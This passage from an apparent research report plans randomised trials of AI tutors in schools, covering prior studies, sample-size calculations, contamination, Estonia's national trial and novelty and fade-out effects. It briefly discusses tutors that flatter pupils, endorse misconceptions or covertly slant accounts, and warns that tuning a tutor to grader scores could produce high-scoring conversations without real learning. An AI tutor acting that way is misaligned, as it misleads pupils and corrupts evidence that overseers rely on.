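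That comparison leaves out everyone who failed at an earlier step, and the lessons affected who failed. Among all students assessed, 23% of those who had the lessons reached a correct judgement, compared with 12% of those who didn't. The lessons nearly doubled the share who could correctly judge a claim from their own lives, but most students still couldn't.

Even when students judged advice correctly, this didn't clearly affect their decisions. Students with and without the lessons gave similar reasons for following the advice or not. Personal experience was by far the most common reason in both groups (84% and 90%), although the lessons had taught that it is an unreliable basis for most claims.

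The hypothetical trial of 80 schools could use the same diary once a year, with claims from history and science as well as health. Ten pupils per school would produce 800 diaries, few enough to mark by hand. The diaries would complement the search task, in which the researchers choose the claims.

In the secondary trials, the researchers also looked for harm, which is rare in education studies. Half of the teachers had sometimes or often seen students rely on the false claims that the lessons used as examples. About 18% of students found the lessons stressful, and 77% had challenged their teachers because of them, which most did not find unpleasant. The researchers asked these questions only in schools that had the lessons, so they can't tell how many students would have believed the false claims anyway. A trial of AI tutors should ask such questions in both the tutored group and the control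 group.

### Four sessions in Bihar

In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a course on health misinformation for students aged 13 to 18 in Bihar, India's poorest state. They enrolled about 13,500 students in 583 villages and randomly assigned each village to either this course or four sessions of conversational English. The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks. Students learned about biased thinking and how to check sources, and practised talking to a relative who shares a false claim.

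After the course, students rated four true and four false health stories. Only two of the eight had come up in class. About four months later, the researchers telephoned a random subset of 2,059 students and one parent or guardian of each, and added political stories that had spread during India's 2024 election.

| Outcome | Soon after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Students' discernment, health stories | 0.32 SD | 0.26 SD |
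| Students' discernment, political stories | Not tested | 0.31 SD |
| Students' ability to judge sources | 0.21 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Parents' discernment, health stories | Not tested | 0.27 SD |

The drop from 0.32 to 0.26 SD may not be real, because the 95% confidence interval at four months runs from about 0.17 to 0.35 SD. The effect on judging sources seems to have faded more.

The political result is the most impressive because the course deliberately avoided politics. Students' belief in false political stories fell by 0.31 SD, while their belief in true ones hardly changed (−0.01 SD). This is good evidence that they applied a general skill to a new subject.

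The health stories provide weaker evidence on this point. Soon after the course, students were slightly more doubtful of true stories too. The true stories included claims that nearly everyone already believed, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that seat belts reduce injuries. A student who had started to doubt less familiar truths might still accept these claims. A tutor trial should therefore include true claims that students find surprising.

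Parents improved about as much as their children, perhaps because students brought home handouts and homework.

On average, the course did not affect either measure of behaviour. In one, students entered a lottery and chose whether the prize would be a newspaper or an entertainment magazine subscription. In the other, they could volunteer to correct false rumours in their community. Most students gave the most favourable answers whichever course they had taken, which left little room to improve. Only boys became more willing to act, a difference Amar and colleagues attribute to norms that discourage girls from public confrontation.

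The English course made the comparison much stronger because both groups spent time with a visiting teacher and worked towards a government certificate. Attention and gratitude are therefore unlikely to explain the difference. In the Informed Health Choices trials, the comparison schools got no extra lessons, and Chesire and colleagues acknowledge that Kenyan students who took the lessons may have tried harder in the test. But the two Bihar courses had different kinds of teacher. The misinformation course's teachers included journalists and fact-checkers, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the teachers from that of the content.

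### New textbooks in China

In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied a reform that, unlike these programmes, was meant to change contested beliefs. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high-school textbooks, province by province, explicitly to shape young people's political views. The researchers used official documents to identify which attitudes the government wanted to change, and checked that the textbooks had changed accordingly. They then surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had used the new textbooks at school and some the old ones.

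Simply comparing those two groups would be misleading, because they came from different provinces and were different ages. The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, province A introduces the new textbooks in 2006 and province B in 2008, and former pupils rate their trust in officials from 0 to 100:

| Started high school in | Province A | Province B |
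|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 50 (old textbooks) | 54 (old textbooks) |
| 2007 | 57 (new textbooks) | 56 (old textbooks) |
| Change | +7 | +2 |

Trust rose by 2 points in province B without new textbooks, so the method assumes that it would also have risen by 2 points in province A without them. The other 5 points of province A's increase are the estimated effect of the textbooks. Because the provinces switched in different years, Cantoni and colleagues could combine many such comparisons.

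They found that the reform often worked. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more and had more positive views of how China is governed. They were also more sceptical of free markets, and their views on democracy had changed. All of them had left school when they were surveyed, so the effects had lasted at least until university. The evidence on behaviour was mixed.

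Something else, such as faster economic growth, could also have changed attitudes in some provinces, but growth would have affected people who started school a year too early for the new textbooks as well. To explain the results, another cause would have to start with the first year group to use the new textbooks, in one province after another. The method is less reliable if the effect grows as teachers get used to the textbooks, because attitudes in a province that switched early are then still changing, which makes it a poor comparison for one that switches later.

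The choice of students is a bigger problem. Peking University is one of the most selective in China, and the reform changed the university entrance exam as well as the textbooks, so students who absorbed the new material especially well may have been more likely to get in. If so, the effect on ordinary pupils would be smaller. The exam also gave everyone a reason to learn the official answers, and some students may have repeated them in the survey without believing them. Admitting to distrust of officials in a survey could also feel risky in China.

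This study is still the closest parallel for a history tutor, because it concerns what pupils read over several school years rather than a skill they practised. Researchers can also use its method to study a tutor when nobody tested the pupils at the start. If schools introduce the tutor in different years, researchers can survey former pupils later and compare year groups. They would need a record of when each school started, and preferably of what the tutor told its pupils.

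### Philosophy for Children in England

A larger trial may not reproduce a good first result. In Philosophy for Children, a teacher leads pupils in discussing open questions, such as whether it is ever right to lie, and encourages them to give reasons and respond to one another. Gorard, Siddiqui and See evaluated the programme in 48 English primary schools and in 2015 reported gains of about two months' extra progress in reading and mathematics, although the discussions taught neither subject. In 2021, the National Foundation for Educational Research reported that a trial in 198 schools had found no gain in reading.

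The first evaluation may have overestimated the effect by chance, or its schools may have used the programme more fully. Either way, the evidence that lessons in thinking raise marks in other subjects is weak. Nsangi and colleagues had expected the health lessons to improve marks in English and science, partly because of the British results. In the Ugandan schools that supplied exam records, average total marks differed by only about one point out of 100 between the groups.

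The larger English trial is good evidence against buying Philosophy for Children to raise reading scores. But a reading exam is a poor test of whether pupils have learned to consider objections, so their reasoning habits could have changed without affecting their scores.

### Planning a tutor trial with these results

The Bihar course spent six hours on misinformation, and the secondary health lessons took about seven hours as planned. An AI tutor might spend a few seconds on a source's reliability while helping with history homework. The covert hints about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested had about a tenth of the Bihar course's initial effect, although attitudes and discernment are too different for an exact comparison. A research team that expected a tutor to have an effect of 0.3 SD because a course did would probably recruit far too few schools.

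Researchers can also use direct teaching to test their measures. Before the invented trial starts, they could give randomly chosen classes in a few other schools a short course on checking claims, then give all the classes the search task. If the course didn't change how many claims pupils checked, the task would probably not detect a subtler effect of the tutor. If the course did change it, a later finding that the tutor had no effect would be much more informative.

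Tests that stay close to the lessons tend to show larger effects, as Chesire and colleagues acknowledge about their own. They estimate an effect of 0.55 SD in Kenya after a year, on a test that covered exactly the nine ideas in the lessons. The Ugandan primary test included two extra questions on an idea the lessons had left out: that people may get better after a treatment without the treatment having caused it. In the schools with the lessons, the share of children who answered both questions correctly was about 22 percentage points higher, on average, for the 12 ideas in the lessons, and 11 points higher for the extra idea. This suggests that about half of the gain carried over to a closely related idea, though one idea is too few for a reliable figure.

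In the invented trial, researchers could measure the same thing by testing pupils both on claims that the tutor has often discussed, according to its logs, and on claims from subjects it doesn't teach, such as health or sport. They should report the two sets of results separately. If pupils improved only on the familiar claims, they would have learned some answers but not how to check a claim.

As in Bihar, the trial could also give the comparison schools something of similar appeal, such as drawing software with the same number of training days and visits. Pupils with the tutor would then be less likely to try harder than the others simply because their school had received something new. The software would have to exclude chatbots and any teaching about history, science or evidence. A ministry might object that it is choosing between the tutor and nothing, so the trial would not match its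 choice exactly. That drawback is probably worth accepting when measuring beliefs and habits, because effort and eagerness to please can easily be mistaken for an effect of the tutor.

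## Assigning students and calculating how many are needed

Researchers can randomly assign an AI tutor to individual pupils, classes or whole schools. This choice affects how many pupils the trial needs and what its result means. In a four-year trial, researchers also have to deal with problems they could ignore in an eight-week one, such as schools forming new classes every year and pupils in the comparison group starting to use chatbots on their own.

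### Pupils, classes or schools

Assigning pupils individually gives the most precise estimate for a given number of pupils, because those with and without the tutor share the same school and teachers. But classmates without the tutor can pick up some of its effects.

Pupils in the same class also notice when classmates get something different. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* describes a randomised experiment (2025) within one Hungarian university course, where students' protests eventually reached the State Secretary for Higher Education. The researchers had to merge the test group with the control group for the final exam. Parents of 12-year-olds could easily protest too.

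Assigning whole classes, as Google did in Sierra Leone, reduces copying and works well for a term, but not over four years, because a class that used the tutor this year may be split across four classes next year. Year groups stay together for longer. A randomly chosen half of the schools could give the tutor to the pupils who start in 2027, and the other half could give it to those who start in 2028. But the same teachers would teach both year groups, and they could use the tutor's methods with the group that doesn't have it.

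Assigning whole schools to use the tutor or go without keeps the two groups most separate, and it matches the decision of a ministry that buys tutors for schools. However, researchers must recruit many more schools, and half of them get nothing in return for four years. Promising those schools the tutor at the end makes them less likely to withdraw. To make the groups more alike, researchers can pair schools with similar past results and toss a coin to decide which school in each pair gets the tutor first. Pupils should take the first tests before the coin toss, so that its outcome can't affect their answers.

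### What 80 schools can detect

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a trial has a good chance, usually 80%, of finding. For a trial that assigns whole schools, the formula is:

MDE = 2.8 × √[ s(1 − B) ÷ (p(1 − p)J) + (1 − s)(1 − W) ÷ (p(1 − p)Jn) ]

| Term | Meaning | Invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| J | Number of schools | 80 |
| n | Pupils tested in each school | 100 |
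| p | Share of schools that get the tutor | 0.5 |
| s | Share of the variance in scores that lies between schools | 0.05 |
| B | Share of the between-school variance that baseline measures explain | 0.5 |
| W | Share of the within-school variance that baseline measures explain | 0.4 |

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant at the 5% level (the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate). If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would miss it. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of trials would detect it.

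Differences between schools add 0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.25 × 80) = 0.00125 to the variance of the estimate, and differences between pupils in the same school add 0.95 × 0.6 ÷ (0.25 × 80 × 100) = 0.000285. The total is 0.001535, and its square root is 0.039. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives an MDE of about 0.11 SD.

Differences between schools account for only 5% of the variance but 81% of the uncertainty, because there are 8,000 pupils but only 80 schools. Testing more pupils in the same schools would barely reduce that uncertainty. Even with unlimited pupils in each school, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) would be 0.10 SD.

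| Version of the trial | MDE |
|---|---|
| 80 schools, 100 pupils each | 0.110 SD |
| The same, without baseline measures | 0.153 SD |
| 80 schools, 50 pupils each | 0.119 SD |
| 160 schools, 50 pupils each | 0.084 SD |
| 80 schools, 30% of pupils lost from each | 0.114 SD |
| 30% of schools lost, leaving 56 | 0.131 SD |

Losing 30% of the pupils barely affects the trial's precision. The main danger of pupil dropout is bias, because the pupils who leave the tutor schools may differ from those who leave the other schools. Losing whole schools reduces precision more, so researchers should put more effort into keeping a reluctant head teacher in the trial than into tracing every absent pupil at a willing school.

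An MDE of 0.11 SD is smaller than the changes that matter in the invented trial. If the number of claims that pupils check has an SD of 4, the MDE equals 0.44 of a claim, against a threshold of one claim. On a 100-point belief scale with an SD of 20, it equals 2.2 points, against a threshold of 5. Unreliable questions slightly increase the true effect needed, to 0.13 SD for the eight-statement scale described earlier, which had a reliability of 0.73.

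The trial would need about 830 schools to detect a much smaller effect, such as the 0.034 SD that eight weeks of covert argument produced in American adults. Few education ministries could arrange a trial that large, and a change this small would be far below the threshold anyway.

The assumptions behind these figures are guesses, since nobody has followed these outcomes in pupils for four years. If 10% of the variance lay between schools instead of 5%, the MDE would rise to about 0.15 SD. Researchers can estimate this share from the first tests, while there is still time to recruit more schools. It is harder to predict how much of the variance baseline measures will explain. A pupil's persistence at 12 may predict persistence at 16 fairly well, but a pupil's view of the First World War at 12 probably predicts little about their view at 16.

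Assigning the 8,000 pupils individually within schools would remove the uncertainty from differences between schools and reduce the MDE to 0.047 SD, provided the tutor works about equally well in every school. If comparison pupils picked up half of the tutor's effect from their classmates, a true effect of 0.11 SD would appear as 0.055 SD, and the trial would still have a better than 80% chance of detecting it. Whole-school assignment becomes more sensitive only if comparison pupils pick up more than about 57% of the effect.

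If researchers assigned students individually within each school, they wouldn't know how much of the tutor's effect had spread to the comparison group. They could establish that the tutor changed something and still underestimate the change by half, when the study is meant to judge whether the change is large enough to matter. This is the reason to assign whole schools, even though doing so requires more students.

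### When every school will get a tutor

A ministry that has decided to give every school the tutor can still create a temporary comparison group by drawing lots to decide which schools start first, as El Salvador could. A draw is also fairer than starting with the best-equipped schools.

How the ministry divides the schools strongly affects what the study can detect. Suppose 20 of the 80 invented schools start each year. At the end of the third year, 20 schools have used the tutor for three years and 20 have never used it, and comparing those two groups directly gives an MDE of about 0.16 SD. If 40 schools start at once and the other 40 wait, the MDE stays at 0.11 SD. If the late schools join after two years, researchers get a good estimate of the effect of two years' use, but after that they are comparing longer use with shorter use.

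If every pupil must have access to the tutor from the start, researchers can randomise encouragement to use it. A random half of schools get something that increases use, such as a request that teachers plan two lessons a week around the tutor. Dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in use gives the complier effect, which is the average effect on pupils who use the tutor only because of the encouragement.

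That division means the design needs many more schools. If encouragement raises the share of regular users from 40% to 60%, an effect of 0.11 SD across all pupils corresponds to 0.55 SD among those whose use changed (0.11 ÷ 0.20). Detecting an effect of 0.11 SD among only those pupils would take 2,000 schools, 25 times as many as detecting it across all pupils. The encouragement must also affect pupils only by increasing their use of the tutor. An adult who urges pupils to log in and keep trying may make them more persistent even if they never open the tutor. Encouragement may also not increase use much, as happened with the human tutors on the American reading platform.

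Randomising the tutor's features is often more practical. For example, all 80 invented schools could get a tutor, with chance deciding whether it withholds answers until a pupil has tried and, separately, whether it volunteers rival views. That makes four versions with 20 schools each. Researchers can then use all 80 schools to study each feature, comparing the 40 that have it with the 40 that don't. The MDE for each feature is still 0.11 SD, but the MDE for whether one feature changes the effect of the other is 0.22 SD.

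Comparing two versions of a tutor may show a smaller effect than comparing a tutor with no tutor. Polanco-Jimenez and De Witte compared a tailored chatbot with a generic one among 2,440 secondary students and found an intention-to-treat effect of 0.06 SD. Under the assumptions above, detecting an effect of that size would take about 270 schools if whole schools were assigned. But a feature is a setting in an account, so students in the same class can use different versions while all of them still have a tutor. With students assigned individually, 8,000 would be enough.

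Pupils then need to keep the same version of the tutor throughout. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Those assigned AI used one variant of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through a problem, for one subject and another variant for the other. Swapping variants is an efficient way to measure effects on exam scores, but a habit of asking for hints would carry over from one subject to the next.

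A trial of features also can't show what tutoring does compared with no tutoring. In the Turkish high-school experiment, students with the guided tutor did better in the exam than students with the unrestricted chatbot, but no better than students without AI, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. If the experiment had compared only the two AI groups, the guided tutor might have seemed to raise scores. One of the trials in the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, planned for English schools in 2027, will also compare guided AI, standard AI and revision without AI, but it will test pupils only a week or two after they revise.

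### Versions that nobody should test on children

Researchers should not give a random half of pupils a tutor deliberately slanted towards one account of the war, even though this would be the most informative experiment on beliefs. Pupils can't agree to be misled without knowing about the slant, and knowing about it would spoil the experiment. They also can't easily avoid a tutor their school requires, and nobody can promise that a correction four years later would undo the effect.

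Even if the effect is likely to be small and the knowledge would protect millions of other children, researchers can get much of that knowledge in other ways. Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion on adults, and Hossain and colleagues tested a biased assistant on undergraduates. With children, researchers could use a dispute in an invented country, where nobody has a real belief to damage, and explain the slant the same day.

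A reasonable rule is to assign students a version of the tutor only if a well-informed school might choose it for its own pupils. Tutors that withhold answers and tutors that give them both meet this rule, because experiments have had conflicting results on whether withholding answers helps. A tutor that endorses misconceptions, or flatters pupils to keep them talking, does not meet it. Researchers also should not randomise how the tutor responds to a child in danger.

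To follow this rule when testing the comparison of rival views, both versions of the tutor should give the balanced account that the syllabus requires. One version would also, without being asked, present the best case for an explanation the pupil has rejected and invite a reply. The trial would then measure the benefit of that extra step rather than the harm of leaving a side out.

Leaving the comparison schools without a tutor is acceptable while nobody knows whether four years with one does more good than harm. The answer could become clear during the trial, so a group independent of the researchers and the company should review the results each year and have the power to stop the trial.

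### When comparison pupils use chatbots at home

Contamination occurs when the comparison group uses the tutor or something similar. Researchers can withhold the tutor from 40 schools, but they can't stop pupils there from using ChatGPT on their phones. By early 2024, 90% of Estonian upper-secondary students had used AI for learning, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Younger pupils use it too. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report, describes a survey of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, 79% of whom had used AI for homework.

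If chatbots affect pupils' beliefs in the same way as the tutor, contamination only shrinks the difference between the groups. Suppose reading a one-sided account of the war shifts a pupil's belief by 5 points out of 100, and 65% of pupils in the tutor schools read one. If no comparison pupils did, the average difference would be 3.25 points, or 0.16 SD, which the invented trial would probably detect. If 40% of comparison pupils got the same account from a chatbot at home, the difference would fall to 1.25 points (0.25 × 5), or 0.06 SD, and detecting it would take about 250 schools.

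If chatbots and the tutor have different effects, contamination can even reverse the result. In the earlier invented example, pupils with no AI checked 8 of 20 claims, those with the tutor checked 7 and those with a general chatbot checked 6. If 60% of the comparison pupils use a chatbot and the rest use no AI, their group averages 6.8 claims (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8), so the tutor appears to increase checking by 0.2 claims, or 0.05 SD. Compared with a group that used no AI, the tutor would appear to reduce checking by 1 claim, or 0.25 SD.

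Both figures are valid, but a ministry would use the first to see what adding the tutor would change, and a parent would use the second to see whether a child would be better off with no AI at all. A trial in ordinary schools can now estimate only the first. To get closer to the second, researchers could pay a random half of volunteer families to go without chatbots for a term, though such families may be unusual and a term is short.

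Researchers should ask pupils in both groups about their chatbot use before the trial and every year during it. If use among comparison pupils rose from 40% to 80%, that would change what the trial estimates, even if the tutor stayed the same. Researchers should also give both groups of schools the same guidance on using AI at home, because if only the tutor schools offered it, they could mistake its effect for the tutor's. In the European survey, 36% of students had AI do their assignments when teachers gave no guidance, compared with 18% when teachers did, though teachers who give guidance may differ in other ways.

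Pupils with the tutor may also abandon it for a chatbot. Ivo Visak, chief executive of Estonia's national programme, worried about this before students got their tutor. In ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*, he said they already had a device in their pockets that answers everything.

### Estonia's national trial

Estonia is running the largest trial so far that tries to measure how students reason with an AI tutor. Its programme, AI Leap, began in 2025 and covers all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. Teachers got ChatGPT and Gemini accounts in August 2025. Students had to wait until late January 2026 because the law had to change before schools could use AI applications in formal instruction, as Apolitical's *AI Leap* explains.

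OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu developed the students' tutor, which uses ChatGPT with different instructions. A student who asks for an essay about Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for. Developers keep testing the tutor against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes.

The University of Tartu is running the randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. The researchers combine students' conversations with standardised tests, and follow changes in motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. These outcomes are much better than test scores alone, but the trial is short. OpenAI first described it as lasting several months and later, in *The Future Starts in This Room*, as lasting 12 months.

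Published figures for the study's size also differ. OpenAI gives roughly 20,000 students, while slides by Visak (2026) give more than 9,000 in the study. OpenAI's figure is about the number offered the tutor, so it may count everyone with access. OpenAI's announcement and Apolitical's account leave out whether students, classes or schools were assigned at random and what the comparison group received. Apolitical reports that the tutor became available to all students in January, so a lasting comparison probably depends on starting groups at different times, encouraging only some students to use the tutor, or giving students different versions.

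The unit of assignment affects the trial's precision more than the disputed number of students does. With the same assumptions about variance as in the invented trial, and equal groups:

| Unit of assignment | MDE with 9,000 students | MDE with 20,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| 154 schools | 0.084 SD | 0.077 SD |
| Individual students | 0.045 SD | 0.030 SD |

Low use makes effects harder to detect. By March 2026, 7,700 of the 20,000 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those, or about 19% of the 20,000, used the tutor each week. If weekly use changed a habit by 0.25 SD and other students' habits stayed the same, the average effect of access would be only about 0.05 SD. A trial that assigned schools would probably fail to detect it.

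Students in a ten-school pilot in autumn 2025 reported enjoying the tutor and trusting it more, according to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments. Later reactions were less positive. Park reports an average satisfaction of 3.07 out of 5 among 182 students. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026) reports that some students think the tutor asks too many questions and prefer an application that gives the answer at once. These groups are small and were not chosen at random. Jaan Aru, the Tartu researcher who leads the study, also points out that step-by-step guidance supports learning better, but students may not prefer it.

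The team had published no results on learning or reasoning habits by late November 2026. In June, ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* reported that the first findings were due later that year.

Estonia could still run a longer trial with younger pupils. In September 2026 the programme expanded to basic schools, which teach pupils up to about 16, but those pupils can't use the tutor yet, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). If the government eventually gives them access, it could draw lots to decide the order in which schools start.

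### The Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

OpenAI developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, a research group on education, and the Estonian trial is also a test of it. OpenAI describes five parts:

- Instructions that make the model teach in a particular way.
- Classifiers that find "learning moments" in conversations and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors.
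- Graders that score each of those moments, both for whether the student achieved the objective and for how well the conversation followed good teaching practice.
- Graders that follow one student's conversations over time.
- Standard tests from other organisations, of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory, which students take through ChatGPT before, during and after the period of access.

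OpenAI plans to track students' motivation, engagement, persistence, recall and metacognition, which here means how they plan and monitor their own study. Most trials of AI tutors don't follow the same student's persistence over time.

However, most of the suite measures what students do in conversation with the model. A student who never uses it has no conversations to grade, so these scores can't be outcomes in a comparison between a tutor and no tutor. They can help compare two versions of the tutor, but even then, a student may learn to answer this tutor's questions patiently and still give up quickly on a problem without it. The standard tests give better evidence, provided the comparison students take them the same way.

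The suite's published list also leaves out beliefs and values. A risk assessment that the AI Leap foundation commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics names 12 risks. One is "value drift", in which a tutor controlled by an outside company may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that students may withdraw from other people. Measuring motivation and recall would not reveal such changes, so Estonia would need to add questions about them.

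### When the company helps to design the measure

OpenAI supplies the model, helped design the measure and is a partner in the trial. The commentary site Serious Insights objects that OpenAI's education programme involves the company in producing the evidence on what good AI-enabled education looks like, and risks confusing one company's product plans with a country's digital learning. This matters even if no one falsifies anything, because a company naturally defines good learning in terms of what its product encourages, such as frequent and varied conversations. A student who closes the laptop and works alone may then score badly on engagement.

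OpenAI intends to use the suite's results to improve its models. If its engineers adjust the tutor until the graders' scores rise, those scores would no longer be good evidence of how well students reason, because the tutor may have become better at producing conversations that score well without improving students' reasoning.

Defenders can reply that outsiders could hardly do this research alone, because only the company can supply the conversations and change the tutor's instructions. A university leads the trial, and the suite includes tests that OpenAI did not write. OpenAI plans to publish the suite so that others can examine it. Its wider research network, the Learning Lab, is meant to bring in independent researchers, according to the SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*.

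OpenAI has also reported an unflattering result from its study-mode trial. Students with access scored about 15% higher than the comparison group in microeconomics, but in neuroscience the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The company reported technical problems that affected study time in neuroscience. According to Park's summary of its November 2026 report, OpenAI advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier can't veto, and accepts that use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning.

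The reply is a good reason to involve the company, but not to let it control the main outcome. OpenAI's own advice is a good standard, and whether the Estonian trial meets it depends on what the partners' agreement lets Tartu publish. In a trial like the invented example, the researchers should register the outcomes, the smallest change that matters and the analysis before the draw, so that no one can later choose the most flattering of 20 scores. Registration doesn't fix a biased measure, so the main outcomes should be tasks that the company neither wrote nor saw in advance, such as the search task. If researchers also use the company's graders, they should score old and new conversations with the same fixed version.

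The university should hold the assignment list and the test answers, and it should receive every consenting pupil's conversations, not just a selection made by the company. Its contract should let it publish without the company's approval. Other researchers should be able to repeat the analysis on the coded data, on a secure server if necessary. Google's trial in Sierra Leone met part of this standard by registering its analysis and using an outside testing firm. The three English trials go further because outside research organisations will run them, although two will test products from Google or Microsoft.

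## Telling novelty, fade-out and slow accumulation apart

A trial that tests pupils only once can't show whether the tutor's effect is growing, has levelled off or will soon disappear. A novelty effect lasts only while a tool is new to its users. Fade-out happens when an effect shrinks after a programme ends, and the share that remains is the persistence rate. In slow accumulation, the effect grows while pupils keep using the tutor, because each month adds a little to what is left from earlier months.

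The table shows how each pattern might look in the invented trial, as the difference between tutor schools and comparison schools in SDs.

| Pattern | After 6 weeks | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 | End of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty; schools keep the tutor | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow accumulation; schools keep the tutor | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
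| Fade-out; schools lose the tutor after year 2 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A six-week trial would detect a large novelty effect but miss the slowly accumulating effect, which is the only one that still matters when the pupils are 16. Yearly tests would miss almost all of the novelty effect.

### Effort that lasts a few weeks

In 1983 the psychologist Richard Clark argued that media such as television and computers deliver teaching without improving it, much as a lorry delivers food without making it more nourishing. When students learned more from a computer, he suspected that either the lesson was better or the students had worked harder because the computer was new. A gain from novelty should shrink as students get used to the computer. An AI tutor writes its own explanations, so it does more than deliver teaching, but students may still try harder with it in the first few weeks.

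Later tests mostly concern gamification, which adds features such as badges and leaderboards to ordinary exercises. *Overcoming the novelty effect in online gamified learning systems* describes the usual pattern as high initial activity that drops after a few weeks. *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* (2022) followed 756 Brazilian university students through a 14-week programming course. The 2016 students used a plain exercise website, while the 2017 and 2018 students used a version in which correct solutions won weapons for fighting a monster. Every two weeks, the researchers compared how often students logged in, how long they worked and how many solutions they submitted.

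The game's effect began to fall after four weeks and kept falling for two to six weeks. It then partly recovered, which the researchers attribute to growing familiarity. A study that stopped in week eight could therefore have underestimated the game's later effect. But different year groups used the two versions, and the analysis left out students who failed the course for poor attendance, 24.2% of those with the game and 19.7% of those without. If some of these students stopped attending because the game bored them, the results understate its decline.

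Novelty effects don't appear everywhere. The same paper cites a study by Tsay and colleagues in which the effect of gamification declined in the first term but, after a change of design, didn't decline in the second. It also cites a meta-analysis by Sailer and Homner that found no significant link between a programme's length and its effect on behaviour.

Reviews of generative AI also disagree about whether study length matters. *The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes* (2025) found stronger effects in short studies with small samples. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* tested study length too, but found that only sample size and the type of test mattered. Small studies had an average effect of 1.22 SD and large ones 0.55 SD. Short studies may show stronger effects because their samples are smaller, so comparing them with long ones is a poor way to detect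 novelty. Testing the same pupils repeatedly is better.

### Usage logs and staggered starts

Researchers can use logs to see when interest wears off, provided they count the students who have stopped using the tutor. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) analysed 11,406 students at several institutions who had access to an AI tutor. About 61% tried it, and the median user had only five conversations. The number of users peaked early in the semester and then fell, while conversations per user kept rising.

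That rise can be misleading, because the average per user goes up when occasional users leave. Suppose 60 of 100 pupils have two conversations each in week 2, and 20 of them have five each in week 20. Conversations per user have risen from 2 to 5, but conversations per pupil have fallen from 1.2 to 1.0, so researchers should report both.

Researchers can't establish from logs alone that an effect came from novelty. If pupils stop using the tutor and its effect disappears, the tutor may have worked only because it was new, or it may work whenever pupils use it. Researchers can learn more by staggering the start. In the invented trial, a random 20 of the 40 tutor schools could start in September and the other 20 in January. In mid-February, the late starters would have had the tutor for about six weeks and the early starters for more than five months. Both groups would be using the same version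 at the same time of year, so a larger effect among the late starters would suggest novelty.

With 20 schools in each group, this comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 SD or larger. Half of the tutor schools would also lose a term of use. Researchers may prefer to give the search task to a sample of pupils after six weeks and again at the end of the year. They should repeat the early test after any major redesign, because pupils will find the tutor new again if it suddenly talks or opens by itself.

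### What remains after a programme ends

*How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) analysed 87 randomised comparisons from 69 studies. The programmes lasted about seven months on average and covered topics such as reading, social skills and avoiding drugs. The children were 14 or younger at the start. The average effect was 0.30 SD when the programmes ended, 0.21 SD after 6 to 12 months and 0.07 SD after one to two years. Later estimates were around 0.10 SD, but few studies continued that long, and those that did had started with larger effects.

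To predict the effect on an outcome 6 to 12 months after a programme, Watts and colleagues fitted a simple formula:

later effect = 0.46 × first effect + 0.06

A first effect of 0.30 SD gives a predicted later effect of 0.46 × 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.20 SD, so about two-thirds would remain. A first effect of 0.10 SD gives 0.11 SD, which means no fade-out. The proportions differ because of the constant, 0.06, which is the average later effect on outcomes that the programme had not changed at first. It may arise because programmes also work through things the first test didn't measure. Watts and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect error and the peculiarities of individual studies, in which case we can't assume it applies to other programmes.

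For programmes that began after early childhood, the formula was 0.56 times the first effect plus 0.03, which gives 0.20 and 0.09 SD for the same two examples. This formula seems more suitable for 12-year-olds, but the evidence that the age groups differ is weak. The difference was one of 12 tested, would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests, and was in the opposite direction after one to two years.

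The researchers also tried to predict which programmes would last, but features such as length and parental involvement explained very little. Of the 199 effects that started above 0.20 SD, only 37 had not shrunk a year later. The health lessons in East Africa did better than most, keeping at least 70% of their effect on test scores for a year.

The constant of 0.06 doesn't apply to contested beliefs, such as how much weight to give the alliances as a cause of the First World War. Watts and colleagues coded every effect so that a positive number meant a socially desirable change, like a fall in drinking. The constant therefore represents a small extra improvement, but giving the alliances more weight is neither an improvement nor a decline.

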